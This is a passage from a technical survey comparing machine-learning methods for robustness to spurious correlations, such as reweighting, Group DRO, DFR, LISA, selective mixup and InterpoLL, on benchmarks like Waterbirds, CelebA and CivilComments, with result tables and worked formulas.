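Resampling reaches the same balance by changing how often each image is drawn. Oversampling repeats images from the smaller groups until every group matches the largest, so each waterbird on land appears about 62 times per pass. Undersampling drops images until every group is the size of the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images.

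Reweighting and oversampling produce the same gradient on average, but the reweighted gradient varies more from batch to batch. About 69% of ordinary batches of 32 contain no waterbird on land, and when one appears, it gets a weight of 21. A balanced batch of the same size contains eight on average.

Balancing doesn't always help. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fine-tuned models on datasets of fixed size while raising one subgroup's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any, but a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its data included none from that source. A subgroup's share affected accuracy more when the pretrained model's representations of the subgroups were further apart. If those representations barely differ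 within a class, blending would also change little, since it moves a majority example only by λ times the difference between the two representations being blended.

### Why the weights lose their effect

Large networks can fit every training example, and this undermines reweighting. Let m be an example's margin. When m is large, the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−m)) is close to e^(−m), so an example with weight w has the loss

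w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 62 thus has the same effect as requiring an extra margin of ln 62, or about 4.1. Once the network fits every training example, further training keeps raising all the margins. An extra 4.1 matters when margins are around 5 but hardly at all when they are around 100. In the limit, a linear classifier reaches the same maximum-margin solution with or without the weights. *UMIX* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier proofs and experiments that reach this conclusion for large networks.

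Margins grow slowly, so reweighting can still work if training stops early enough. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found that the performance of reweighted models deteriorated during training on several datasets, so they also reported results from an earlier checkpoint. They chose it by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels for that set. Oversampling loses its effect for the same reason as reweighting. Undersampling keeps its effect because it changes which examples the network has to fit, but it discards most of the data.

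Repeating the same 56 photographs 62 times per pass can also lead a network to memorise them instead of learning what a waterbird looks like. Same-class blending can combine each photograph with any of 1,057 majority waterbirds at any ratio, so the same blend almost never recurs. Han and colleagues give this as their reason for combining weights with mixup. The protection is only partial because, as shown earlier, a linear head that has memorised two representations also fits every blend of them.

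### Group DRO and Just Train Twice

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced along with Waterbirds, adjusts the weights during training. Its objective is the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, instead of the average. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group and alternates between two updates:

q_g ← q_g × exp(η L_g), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1
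θ ← one gradient step on Σ_g q_g L_g

Here L_g is the average loss in group g, and η sets how fast the weights change. With η = 0.01, the weight of a group with a loss of 2 grows about 2% per step relative to that of a group with a loss of 0.1. If the losses stayed the same for 100 steps, its relative weight would grow almost sevenfold.

Group DRO's weights depend only on training losses, so they stop being informative once the network fits every group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant to tune. This gives more weight to small groups, where a low training loss is a less reliable guide to performance on new images. Giannone and colleagues list Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 84.6% without this adjustment and 91.4% with it.

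After its brief first run, Just Train Twice trains a new model on the loss

L = r × (sum of losses in the error set) + (sum of losses on all other examples)

Every example in the error set gets the same multiplier r, so the method does not aim for equal groups. Users choose r and the length of the first run based on worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set.

### LISA against reweighting and Group DRO

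Yao and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy on four datasets. Their Colored MNIST has two classes of digits, with colour as the shortcut. Because 25% of the labels are flipped at random, a classifier that uses only the digit's shape cannot do much better than 75% accuracy.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0% | 63.7% | 47.8% | 56.0% |
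| Reweighting | 66.0% | 88.0% | 83.3% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 68.6% | 90.6% | 87.2% | 70.0% |
| Ordinary mixup with reweighting | 71.8% | 85.6% | 88.0% | 66.1% |
| LISA | 73.3% | 89.2% | 89.3% | 72.6% |

Most of the improvement over ERM comes from giving small groups more weight, which every method below the first row does in some way. LISA improves on plain reweighting by 1.2 to 7.3 percentage points. It beats Group DRO on three datasets and trails it on Waterbirds by about as much as results vary between runs. On Colored MNIST and CelebA, randomly paired mixup with reweighting comes within 1.5 points of LISA, so selective pairing contributes little there. Selective pairing seems to matter more on CivilComments, where random pairing did worse than reweighting alone.

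The ranking changes under a different setup. The table shows results on a shared benchmark, as listed in *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler, 2025). It gives worst-group accuracy when group labels are available for both the training and validation sets. DFR (deep feature reweighting) retrains only the last layer.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
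|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 86.9% | 89.7% | 65.3% |
| Resampling | 77.7% | 87.4% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 89.0% | 70.6% |
| DFR | 91.0% | 90.4% | 69.6% |
| LISA | 88.7% | 86.5% | 73.7% |

On CelebA, LISA now trails reweighting by 3.2 points, whereas Yao and colleagues found it 6.0 points ahead. Neither reweighting nor resampling is consistently better. Group DRO scores 78.6% on Waterbirds here, compared with 90.6% in Yao and colleagues' experiments and 91.4% in the original figure that Giannone and colleagues copied. This spread of almost 13 points is larger than any lead LISA had over reweighting.

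When training labels are missing, LISA scores exactly the same as ordinary mixup on the same benchmark (both get 57.8% on CelebA, for example), presumably because it then has no groups to pair across.

### Just Mix Once against Just Train Twice

Just Mix Once and Just Train Twice can start from the same set of misclassified examples, which allows a closer comparison of blending with repetition. Giannone and colleagues tested both methods with inferred minority examples and with true ones.

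| Minority set | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred | Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 82.8% | 72.6% |
| Inferred | Just Mix Once | 88.5% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| True | Just Train Twice | 75.9% | 57.2% | – |
| True | Just Mix Once | 86.1% | 85.6% | – |

With inferred examples, blending gains less than two points on the image datasets and nothing on MNLI. However, a breakdown by group elsewhere in the paper gives different MNLI figures, 70.6% for Just Train Twice and 73.5% for Just Mix Once, so the MNLI comparison is uncertain. On Waterbirds, blending raises accuracy on both minority groups (by 1.8 and 1.4 points) and lowers it by 1.1 points on images of waterbirds on water. The image scores also come from the best of five runs by worst-group accuracy, which favours whichever method varies more between runs.

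The gap is far wider with the true minority examples. Giannone and colleagues attribute the collapse of Just Train Twice to excessive oversampling. At a multiplier of 50, for instance, a perfect error set would give minority images 72% of the total weight on Waterbirds, compared with 34% for the imperfect error set they found after 60 epochs.

However, the network's average accuracy, which majority groups dominate, was 96.7%, close to ERM's 97.6%. On CelebA it was 93.4%, against 95.6% for ERM. We would expect the network to get worse on majority images if the background now pointed to the wrong class for most of the training weight. Memorisation would produce high accuracy on majority images and failure on new minority images. This is the best evidence in these comparisons that mixing with many partners protects against memorising a few repeated examples, although a smaller multiplier might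 have helped Just Train Twice too.

### UMIX: weights on blended examples

Han and colleagues combine the two ideas in UMIX (uncertainty-aware mixup). They first train a model with ERM and record, after each epoch, which training examples it gets wrong. An example's uncertainty uᵢ is the share of T recorded epochs in which the model misclassified it, and its weight is

wᵢ = 1 + η uᵢ

where η here sets the strength of the weighting. The recording starts only after some epochs, because early predictions are unreliable. A second model then trains on randomly paired examples with the loss

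(1 − λ) wᵢ ℓ(f(x̃), yᵢ) + λ wⱼ ℓ(f(x̃), yⱼ)

where x̃ is the blended input. With all weights equal to 1, this is ordinary mixup. UMIX does not choose partners by class or group, so it rarely blends a majority and a minority example of the same class. If the minority partner was misclassified in every recorded epoch and the majority partner in none, such a blend counts 1 + λη times as much as a blend of two easy examples.

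| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 86.0% | 81.1% | 67.4% |
| UMIX | 90.0% | 85.3% | 70.1% |
| UMIX, no group labels in validation | 88.9% | 84.6% | – |

Han and colleagues took LISA's scores from Yao and colleagues. UMIX scores slightly higher than LISA on Waterbirds but about four points lower on CelebA and 2.5 points lower on CivilComments, without using training labels. Ordinary mixup did worse than ERM on Waterbirds, so the weights are essential. It is less clear how much mixup adds, because the main comparisons do not include the same weights without it.

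Averaging over many epochs is steadier than using the mistakes of one checkpoint, but a mislabelled example could still receive the maximum weight of 1 + η. Han and colleagues assume the training labels contain no noise.

### Last-layer retraining

DFR rests on the claim that ERM already learns the core features and merely gives them too little weight in the head. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, propose the following procedure:

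1. Train the whole network with ERM, without group labels.
2. Discard the head and run a small held-out dataset through the encoder. The dataset has the same number of examples from each group, so the shortcut does not predict the label.
3. Fit a logistic regression to those representations and use it as the new head.

For stability, the regression is fitted ten times on different balanced subsets and the weights are averaged. Fitting on held-out data works considerably better than reusing the training data, probably because the encoder has memorised the minority examples in the training data and represents them more clearly than it would new ones.

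To test the claim about core features, they trained ResNet-50 with ERM on versions of Waterbirds and measured its worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
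| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any exceptions could recognise the birds once the misleading background was removed. However, these networks were first trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, so they may have learned to recognise birds then.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained smaller networks on composite images, with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as the shortcut and the core feature in the bottom half. When the shortcut matched the label in 95% or 99% of examples, networks with a retrained last layer did almost as well as a network trained without the shortcut. At 100%, the original networks had zero accuracy on their worst group. Retraining the last layer still gave high accuracy when the core feature was a digit (7 or 9) or a garment (coat or dress), but not when it was a photograph of a car or truck. Mixing methods cannot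 work at 100% because the training set contains no minority examples to mix, whereas last-layer retraining with DFR needs them only in the held-out set.

### What this means for better representations

Izmailov and colleagues tested a version of the argument behind InterpoLL, which is that reweighting mostly improves the head. They trained encoders with ERM, reweighting and Group DRO, then retrained every head with DFR on the same balanced data. Any remaining difference in accuracy should come from the encoders.

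On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while Group DRO's fell slightly, from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across four image and two text datasets, no method's encoder improved on ERM's by more than one or two points. This supports Korakakis and colleagues' view of reweighting, but it weakens the case for InterpoLL, because a better encoder can add little if a new head on an ERM encoder already recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy.

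The argument is limited because Izmailov and colleagues did not test mixing methods, and because text may leave more room for improvement than images. In the shared benchmark, DFR was the best of the five methods on the image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, but scored four points below LISA on CivilComments, a text dataset. Korakakis and colleagues measured how clearly the encoder represents the shortcut rather than the core features, so their probes do not settle the question either. A direct test would be to retrain the head on both an InterpoLL encoder and an ERM encoder with the same balanced data.

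The choice of pretrained model can matter more than the training method. Izmailov and colleagues reached 97% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA by applying ERM and DFR to ConvNext, a more recent image network. Testing whether a mixing method improves representations therefore requires comparing encoders with the same architecture and pretraining.

DFR also has more minority images to learn from. The evenly split Waterbirds validation set gives it about 600, compared with 240 in the training set. Most other methods use the validation images only to choose settings.

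Retraining the last layer does not guarantee robustness. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) tests DFR on skin-lesion images and Waterbirds, and finds that it can improve performance on the worst group but the models remain susceptible to shortcuts. The paper's "worst group" is always the one on which ERM did worst, so another group could fall below it after retraining without affecting the reported score.

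### Labels, cost and settings

The table lists what each method needs beyond ordinary training. Most also benefit from a labelled validation set for choosing when to stop training.

| Method | Group labels | Extra computation | Main extra settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, resampling | Every training example | Almost none | Stopping time |
| Group DRO | Every training example | Almost none | Step size η, adjustment C |
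| Just Train Twice | Validation set | A first model | Length of first run, multiplier |
| DFR | Held-out balanced set | One logistic regression | Regularisation strength |
| UMIX | Validation set (optional) | A first model | η, start and number of recorded epochs, share of batches blended, distribution of λ |
| LISA | Every training example | Little for images | Choice of pairing rule, distribution of λ |
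| Just Mix Once | Validation set | A first model, encoding of partners | Length of first run, distribution of λ, layer |
| InterpoLL | None for the split | A small auxiliary model, encoding of partners | Auxiliary model, distribution of λ, layer |

DFR is the quickest to try on an existing model, since retraining the last layer takes minutes even for large image networks. If someone can label a few hundred held-out examples by group, it is the natural baseline for any mixing method. InterpoLL is more attractive when nobody knows the shortcut, because then examples can't be labeled by group.

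### Rivals from 2025 and 2026

Two recent approaches change quantities that mixing also changes. GERNE, the gradient-extrapolation method of Asaad and colleagues, alters the effective share of minority examples. Each step uses a batch with the usual imbalance, with loss L_b, and a more balanced batch, with loss L_lb. The network then follows the gradient of

L_ext = L_lb + β (L_lb − L_b)

For β above zero, the step goes beyond the balanced batch, in the direction that leads away from the biased one. In expectation, this is the same as training on batches in which the share of a shortcut value within a class is

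p = α + c (β + 1)(1/A − α)

where α is its share in the training data, A is the number of shortcut values and c sets how balanced the second batch is. Among waterbirds, 5% are on land. With c = 0.5, their effective share is 27.5% at β = 0 and 50% at β = 1, which matches resampling. At β = 1.2 it is 54.5%, so the minority becomes the majority.

With training labels, GERNE scored 90.2% on Waterbirds, 92.0% on CelebA and 74.7% on CivilComments, ahead of LISA on all three. In Asaad and colleagues' own tests with 0.5% minority examples, GERNE beat plain resampling by 0.2 points on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and by 7.3 points on portraits.

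Feature shifting changes the representations. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) freeze an ERM encoder and treat an example as minority if its representation is closer to another class's average than to its own. For each class, they compute the midpoint between the average majority and minority representations. They then learn a scale and a shift for each coordinate, shared by all classes, to move every example towards its class's midpoint. Finally, they train a new head on balanced samples.

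Same-class blends at λ = 0.5 also average to that midpoint. InterpoLL's average λ of 0.25 moves majority representations only halfway to it. The shift also applies at test time, whereas blending happens only in training.

The method, called NSF, scored 91.1% on Waterbirds, 84.3% on CelebA, 73.1% on MNLI and 79.5% on CivilComments. It takes seconds once the ERM model is trained. In a separate test on Waterbirds, balanced sampling alone reached 86.9%, shifting the features alone reached 87.9%, and the two together reached 91.4%. Shifting the features therefore added 4.5 points to balanced sampling.

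*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) presents CHORD, a successor that also uses other pretrained encoders to decide which examples are in the minority. It raised the four scores to 93.1%, 89.1%, 75.3% and 80.5%. Replacing the other encoders' proposals with random ones lowered accuracy on CelebA from 89.1% to 75.3%, so finding the right examples still matters a great deal.

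Neither NSF nor CHORD uses group labels, but both fit their corrections on the validation set. On Waterbirds, this gives them the same supply of minority images as DFR. Both also depend on the frozen encoder already containing the core features, and the car-and-truck experiment shows that it does not always contain them.

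## Whether the gain comes from mixing or from resampling

Any method that chooses which examples to blend also changes how often each group appears in training. In *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023) argue that this side effect explains much of the success of selective mixup, their name for any mixup that restricts which pairs it may blend.

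### How choosing pairs changes the training data

Selective mixup draws the first example of each pair from the whole training set, as ERM does, and then picks a partner by some rule. If p is the class shares in the dataset and p̃ the class shares among the partners, the network trains on the average of the two, (p + p̃)/2.

A same-class rule gives p̃ = p, so the class shares don't change. With two classes, a different-class rule pairs every landbird with a waterbird and vice versa, so p̃ = 1 − p and each class makes up exactly half of the training data. In Waterbirds, where 77% of the images show landbirds, blending across classes also corrects the class imbalance.

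Teney and colleagues prove a weaker result for any number of classes C: pairing across classes never makes the class shares less even, as measured by their entropy. In the proof, class i has a share of (1 − p_i)/(C − 1) among the partners, which gives

p̃_i − 1/C = −(p_i − 1/C) / (C − 1)

A class with more than an even share of first examples thus has less than an even share of partners, and averaging the two shares brings the class closer to 1/C. A quarter of the original deviation remains with three classes, and about half remains with many classes.

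The formula assumes that the partner is equally likely to come from any of the other classes. If the method instead picks the partner at random from all examples in the other classes, more partners come from common classes, and with many small classes the shares would hardly change, though the two-class result would be the same.

Rules that also depend on the shortcut change the group shares. The table shows the shares each rule produces on Waterbirds, calculated from the group sizes. They are within about two percentage points of the shares that Teney and colleagues plot.

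| Pairing rule | Landbird, land | Landbird, water | Waterbird, land | Waterbird, water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 73% | 4% | 1% | 22% |
| Different class | 47.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% |
| Same class, different background | 38% | 38% | 12% | 12% |
| Same background, different class | 37% | 13% | 37% | 13% |

Pairing across classes alone balances the classes but leaves the background matching the bird in 95% of examples. Both of LISA's rules (the last two rows) remove the link between background and label before any blending, but only the same-background rule also balances the classes.

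### The sampling-only control

To measure this effect separately, Teney and colleagues ran each pairing rule without blending. They selected pairs as usual, put both members into the batch as ordinary examples and randomly dropped half the batch to keep its size the same. Any difference between this control and ERM must come from resampling, and any difference between the control and selective mixup from blending. Earlier studies of selective mixup had not included this control.

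They compared all the pairing rules, blended and unblended, with ERM, ordinary mixup and plain resampling on five datasets. Results are averages over nine runs unless noted otherwise. The blends used a ratio drawn from Beta(2, 2), so each partner contributed half on average, as in the control.

On Waterbirds, ordinary mixup did worse than ERM, while sampling equally from all four groups helped greatly. The best form of selective mixup, which paired birds of different classes on the same background, did about as well as this resampling alone. The pairing rules also ranked in a similar order with and without blending. Teney and colleagues conclude that resampling explains the whole benefit of selective mixup on this dataset.

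The CivilComments results are less favourable to blending. Pairing toxic with non-toxic comments about the same identity was clearly the best rule for selective mixup, but it worked even better without blending the pairs. None of the many other combinations tested beat drawing equally from every label-identity group. The same-class rule, which Yao and colleagues chose for LISA on this dataset, ranked at or near the bottom both with and without blending. Much of LISA's published result on CivilComments may therefore come from drawing a batch from every group.

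The other three datasets test how well a model handles change over time. In Yearbook, the model classifies school portraits as male or female. It trains on portraits from 1930 to 1970 and is scored on the later period where it does worst. Without blending, only rules that paired different classes improved on ERM, which is consistent with class balancing being the source of the gain. With blending, pairing across classes brought no benefit, but pairing within a class did significantly better than ERM. Since a plain same-class rule leaves the class shares unchanged, this gain must come from the blending. Adding class-balanced resampling to same-class blending gave the best result.

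This is good evidence that same-class blending can help by itself, but it doesn't show whether blending reduces reliance on shortcuts. The partners were drawn from the whole class rather than from a minority, so the gain probably comes from general regularisation.

The task in the arXiv dataset is to predict which of 172 subject categories a preprint belongs to from its title. Resampling to equal class shares severely reduced accuracy because the real shares in later years are still far from equal. Most pairing rules improved on ERM even without blending, and blending then raised accuracy by a roughly constant amount. Unblended pairs gave much higher accuracy than blended ones on new titles from the training years, but lower accuracy on titles from later years.

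To check that class shares were responsible, Teney and colleagues also resampled the training data to match the class shares of the test set, though this would be impossible in practice. Accuracy had risen steadily as a rule's class shares came closer to those of the test set, and the new result fit the same trend.

In MIMIC-Readmission, the model predicts from hospital records whether a patient will return within 15 days. It is scored by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that it ranks a random patient who was readmitted above a random patient who was not. Class-balanced resampling and ordinary mixup each improved on ERM, and blending pairs from different classes did slightly better than either. The best methods combined class-balanced resampling with random partners. They drew 64.3% of their examples from the larger class, close to its 66.5% share in the test data, and blending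 the pairs made almost no difference. Mixing therefore helps at most a little on this dataset once the class shares are close to those in the test data.

### A case where resampling does harm

If selective mixup works by evening out the training data, it should help only when the test data are more even than the training data. Teney and colleagues call this shift toward evenness a "regression toward the mean" and found it in all five datasets. In Waterbirds and CivilComments, the shift comes from the metric, because worst-group accuracy gives rare groups the same importance as common ones.

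They tested the reverse case by swapping the two halves of Yearbook, training models on portraits from 1970 to 2010 and testing them on portraits from 1930 to 1970. This made the classes less balanced in the test data than in the training data. As predicted, methods that had improved accuracy with the original split now reduced it.

The swap is more convincing than the correlations because it changes the direction of the shift while keeping the same images and methods, but it covers only one dataset. All five datasets had shown gains from selective mixup in earlier work, so they were likely to have the pattern that makes resampling useful. The reversed case matters more to a practitioner who wants good average accuracy on future data than to one who cares about the worst group, since the latter goal calls for balanced groups whatever each group's share of the test data.

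### Limits of the study

The experiments were small enough to run on one laptop. The main Waterbirds results come from linear classifiers trained on frozen ResNet-50 features. The CivilComments experiments used frozen features from BERT-tiny, a two-layer model. The Yearbook experiments used a small image network, and the arXiv experiments used a tenth of the dataset.

One of the two ways blending could help is by leading the encoder to learn better features, which a frozen encoder cannot do. Teney and colleagues repeated some experiments with the whole network trainable and found similar results, but they tested only some of the methods this way, with a single run each on CivilComments.

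They also tested only the basic form of selective mixup that Yao and colleagues describe, and left SelecMix and other methods that change the training objective for later work. Their scores can't be compared directly with published ones, because they found errors in existing code, including unexplained constants in LISA's implementation, and reran every baseline.

The conclusion about resampling became weaker between versions. The 2023 preprint attributes "much of the improvements" to resampling, while the final version, Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2024), attributes some of them to it and describes the effects of mixing and resampling as additive and largely independent. The final version also lists CivilComments among the datasets where mixing helps, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that the best pairing rule on that dataset worked better without mixing.

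### LISA's own comparisons

Yao and colleagues had already tried to show that LISA's gains come from weakening the shortcut. LISA scored higher than blending random pairs or pairs from the same group, even when both of those methods gave small groups extra weight. Its lead over the better of the two ranged from 1.3 percentage points on CelebA to 3.3 on CivilComments. Each method had only three runs, with standard deviations of up to 1.1 points, so the CelebA lead is uncertain, but the others are probably real.

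Every method in that comparison blends, so the leads suggest that the choice of pairs matters when blending. They do not show whether blending itself makes a difference once the pairs are chosen, which the sampling-only control measures.

Yao and colleagues also trained on versions of the datasets with equally large groups, where the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

| Method, on balanced data | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
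|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.7% | 88.1% | 86.1% |
| Ordinary mixup | 74.3% | 88.2% | 88.9% |
| LISA | 73.2% | 87.1% | 87.2% |

On balanced data, LISA does about as well as ERM and slightly worse than ordinary mixup. The LISA paper takes this as confirmation that LISA works by removing spurious correlations rather than by general data augmentation. But the resampling explanation predicts the same result, because LISA's pairing has no imbalance to correct. ERM on balanced data also comes close to LISA's worst-group accuracy on the original, skewed data (73.3%, 89.2% and 89.3%), although it is unclear whether the balanced scores are averages or worst-group figures.

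Mixing appears to contribute more on text. On CivilComments, ordinary mixup alone raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 67.2%, even though mixing random pairs doesn't change the group shares. Giving small groups extra weight then lowered it slightly, to 66.1%. In *Reweighted Mixup for Subpopulation Shift* (2023), which weights examples without group labels, weighting improved on plain mixup by 33.8 points on Waterbirds and 38.9 on CelebA, but by only 2.9 on CivilComments. So the two effects are not always as close to additive as they were on arXiv.

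### Whether the criticism applies to InterpoLL

InterpoLL resamples groups within each class, even though it leaves the class shares unchanged by pairing examples of the same class. It takes every partner from the minority, which raises the minority's share of the training material from 5% to 28.75% in the earlier worked example. The exemption that Teney and colleagues note covers only a plain same-class rule, so it does not apply to InterpoLL.

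Korakakis and colleagues did not run a sampling-only control, and their other experiments do not separate the two explanations. For instance, the lower minority accuracy after reversing the blend could come from the stronger shortcut or from the fall in the minority's share from 5% to 3.75%. The mixing ratios that average 0.5 would raise the minority's share to 52.5%, so their poor results could come from too much resampling. Giannone and colleagues found majority-minority pairs better than random same-class pairs, but that comparison has the same problem because the two kinds of pair contain different shares of minority examples.

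Ordinary mixup, with random pairs and no resampling, achieved about half of InterpoLL's gain over ERM on HANS and a third of its gain in minority accuracy on CivilComments. Some of the benefit on text therefore seems to come from blending of any kind. The remaining gains, 6.3 points on HANS and 7.0 on CivilComments, could come from weakening the shortcut, from showing minority examples more often, or from both.

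A closer comparison exists for image classifiers with frozen encoders. Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods*, retrained only the last layer and compared same-class blending across groups with reweighting and undersampling. All three used true group labels. The table gives the worst-group error, averaged over ten runs, so lower is better. (Their Colored MNIST is an easier version of the dataset than LISA's.)

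| Method | Colored MNIST | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.1% | 56.7% | 14.5% |
| Undersampling | 7.0% | 19.3% | 9.9% |
| Reweighting | 5.4% | 21.7% | 10.0% |
| Same-class blending | 6.2% | 22.9% | 10.0% |

Blending was never the best of the three methods, and on Waterbirds they all performed almost identically. Welfert and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, reweighting and undersampling lead to the same classifier for any loss function. Their proof that all three methods have the same worst-group error needs stronger assumptions: normally distributed groups, squared loss, and a shortcut direction unrelated to the core direction once both are scaled by the noise.

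When those two directions are related, the formulas give resampling a slight advantage. Resampling and mixing both train on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label, but mixing also narrows the range of shortcut values within each class. A classifier that responds to the shortcut then makes smaller training errors, so least squares suppresses that response less.

These results apply to a fixed encoder and to ratios symmetric around 0.5. They do not show whether InterpoLL benefits from training the encoder on blends.

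### Blending and resampling at the same minority share

The worked example allows a direct comparison. Suppose we resample the data, without blending, until minority examples make up 28.75%. The shortcut coordinate then averages

0.7125 × 1 + 0.2875 × (−1) = 0.425

within the class, exactly as under InterpoLL. But in other respects the two training sets differ. The last two rows of the table describe a classifier that can use only the shortcut.

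| | Original data | InterpoLL's blends | Resampling to 28.75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shortcut coordinate | 0.90 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| Correlation of shortcut and label | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.425 |
| Examples where the shortcut points to the correct class | 95% | 95% | 71.25% |
| Best weight on the shortcut | 2.9 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| Lowest possible average loss | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.60 |

Resampling weakens the shortcut more than mixing does by every measure except the average, on which the two tie. Resampling does better because it adds examples in which the shortcut predicts the wrong class. Mixing uses the same minority material to make the shortcut fainter in majority examples, where it still predicts the correct class.

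The Gaussian model from the theory section gives the same ranking. With a minority share of 28.75%, resampling has an error of about 30% on minority examples and 7% on majority examples, compared with 55% and 2% for InterpoLL's blends. For a linear classifier in this model, InterpoLL is equivalent to resampling to a minority share of only about 15%.

If InterpoLL beats resampling at the same share, the reason is therefore unlikely to be how mixing changes the shortcut's correlation with the label. Blending each minority example with many partners could make it harder to memorise, as the comparison of Just Mix Once with Just Train Twice suggested, or training on blends could improve the encoder. InterpoLL's weaker correction could also help when the error set is full of ordinary majority examples, or when accuracy on the majority matters.

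### The missing control

A fair control for InterpoLL would keep its error set, partners and mixing ratios, and remove only the averaging. For each majority example x with label y, the procedure would draw a minority partner x_min and a ratio λ as usual, classify both examples separately, and add

(1 − λ) ℓ(head(enc(x)), y) + λ ℓ(head(enc(x_min)), y)

to the batch loss. Minority examples in the batch would keep their ordinary loss. On average, this gives each majority example a weight of 0.75 and each minority example a total weight of 5.75, so the minority's share is 28.75%, the same as in InterpoLL.

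A resampling control should give examples the same weights as the blends do. Teney and colleagues' control keeps a random half of each set of pairs, which suits a mixing ratio that averages 0.5. Applied to InterpoLL, it would give partners twice the weight they have in the blends and raise the minority's share to 52.5%. A worse result could then come from excessive resampling rather than the lack of blending. Just Train Twice is not a matched control either, since it uses its own error set and multiplier.

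The control's gradients also need to match InterpoLL's. If an implementation of InterpoLL treats the partner's representation as a constant, the partner's loss in the control should update only the head. Otherwise the control would train the encoder on minority examples more often than InterpoLL does.

If the head is linear, the usual classification loss is convex in the representation, so the loss on a blend is never greater than the control's weighted loss on the two partners. For example, suppose the network gives the correct label a score of 4 on the majority example and −2 on the minority example, with λ = 0.25. The blend has a score of 2.5 and a loss of 0.08, while the control's loss is 0.55. The blend's loss is lower because the majority example's high score largely offsets the minority example's negative score, whereas the control still penalises the network for misclassifying the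 minority example.

On this reasoning, the control should fit the minority training examples faster than InterpoLL does. If InterpoLL still does better on new minority examples, comparing the two throughout training could help explain why. If InterpoLL pulls ahead only after the control has fitted its minority examples, that would suggest that blending protects against memorisation. An early lead would fit better with an improved encoder. Both methods encode the same examples, so the control should take about as long to train as InterpoLL.

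## The reported gains of InterpoLL examined

Korakakis and colleagues trained BERT-base on six English datasets, with five random seeds each, and compared InterpoLL with nine other remedies for shortcuts and with ERM. InterpoLL scored highest on every test of minority or unfamiliar examples. The main results are strong, but several supporting experiments are weak, and the one on label noise is hard to believe.

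### Main results

MNLI, FEVER and QQP consist of sentence pairs. Each has an ordinary development set, a test set on which the shortcut fails (HANS, the symmetric test set and PAWS, respectively), and a stress test with inputs built to expose particular weaknesses. The other three datasets are CivilComments, FDCL18 (tweets labelled for abusive behaviour) and Amazon-WILDS, where the task is to predict a product review's star rating. The Amazon score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile, so the model does at least this well for about 90% of reviewers.

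| Test | ERM | Group DRO | InterpoLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary | 84.9% | 84.3% | 84.6% |
| HANS | 62.4% | 72.5% | 75.6% |
| FEVER, ordinary | 88.4% | 87.5% | 87.8% |
| FEVER, symmetric | 55.9% | 64.1% | 68.7% |
| QQP, ordinary | 90.2% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| PAWS | 33.8% | 52.9% | 56.9% |
| Stress tests, average of three | 63.1% | 64.7% | 68.9% |
| CivilComments, all comments | 85.2% | 82.1% | 84.7% |
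| CivilComments, minority | 63.5% | 69.5% | 73.9% |
| FDCL18, all tweets | 81.3% | 76.2% | 78.8% |
| FDCL18, minority | 35.6% | 57.3% | 61.2% |
| Amazon-WILDS, tenth percentile | 53.8% | 53.3% | 55.2% |

InterpoLL had the best average on the sentence-pair tests, ahead of Group DRO, even though only Group DRO uses group labels. InterpoLL's lead was 3.9 points on average across HANS, the symmetric set and PAWS, and 4.2 points on both the stress tests and the minority examples of CivilComments and FDCL18. These leads are larger than variation between seeds would explain. On HANS, for example, the lead was 3.1 points and the standard deviation between runs was 0.7.

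InterpoLL's accuracy on ordinary data was slightly lower than ERM's on all five datasets where the paper reports it. The loss averaged 0.4 points on the sentence-pair tasks and was 0.5 points on CivilComments and 2.5 points on FDCL18, where every other remedy lost at least 5 points. The abstract slightly overstates the result by describing the gains as coming without a loss on majority examples.

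Half of the pairs in HANS are entailments, and models that rely on word overlap get nearly all of those right. If InterpoLL does too, its 75.6% score on HANS implies an accuracy of about 51% on the pairs where overlap misleads, compared with about 25% for ERM. That would be a large improvement, but the network would still misclassify about half of those pairs.

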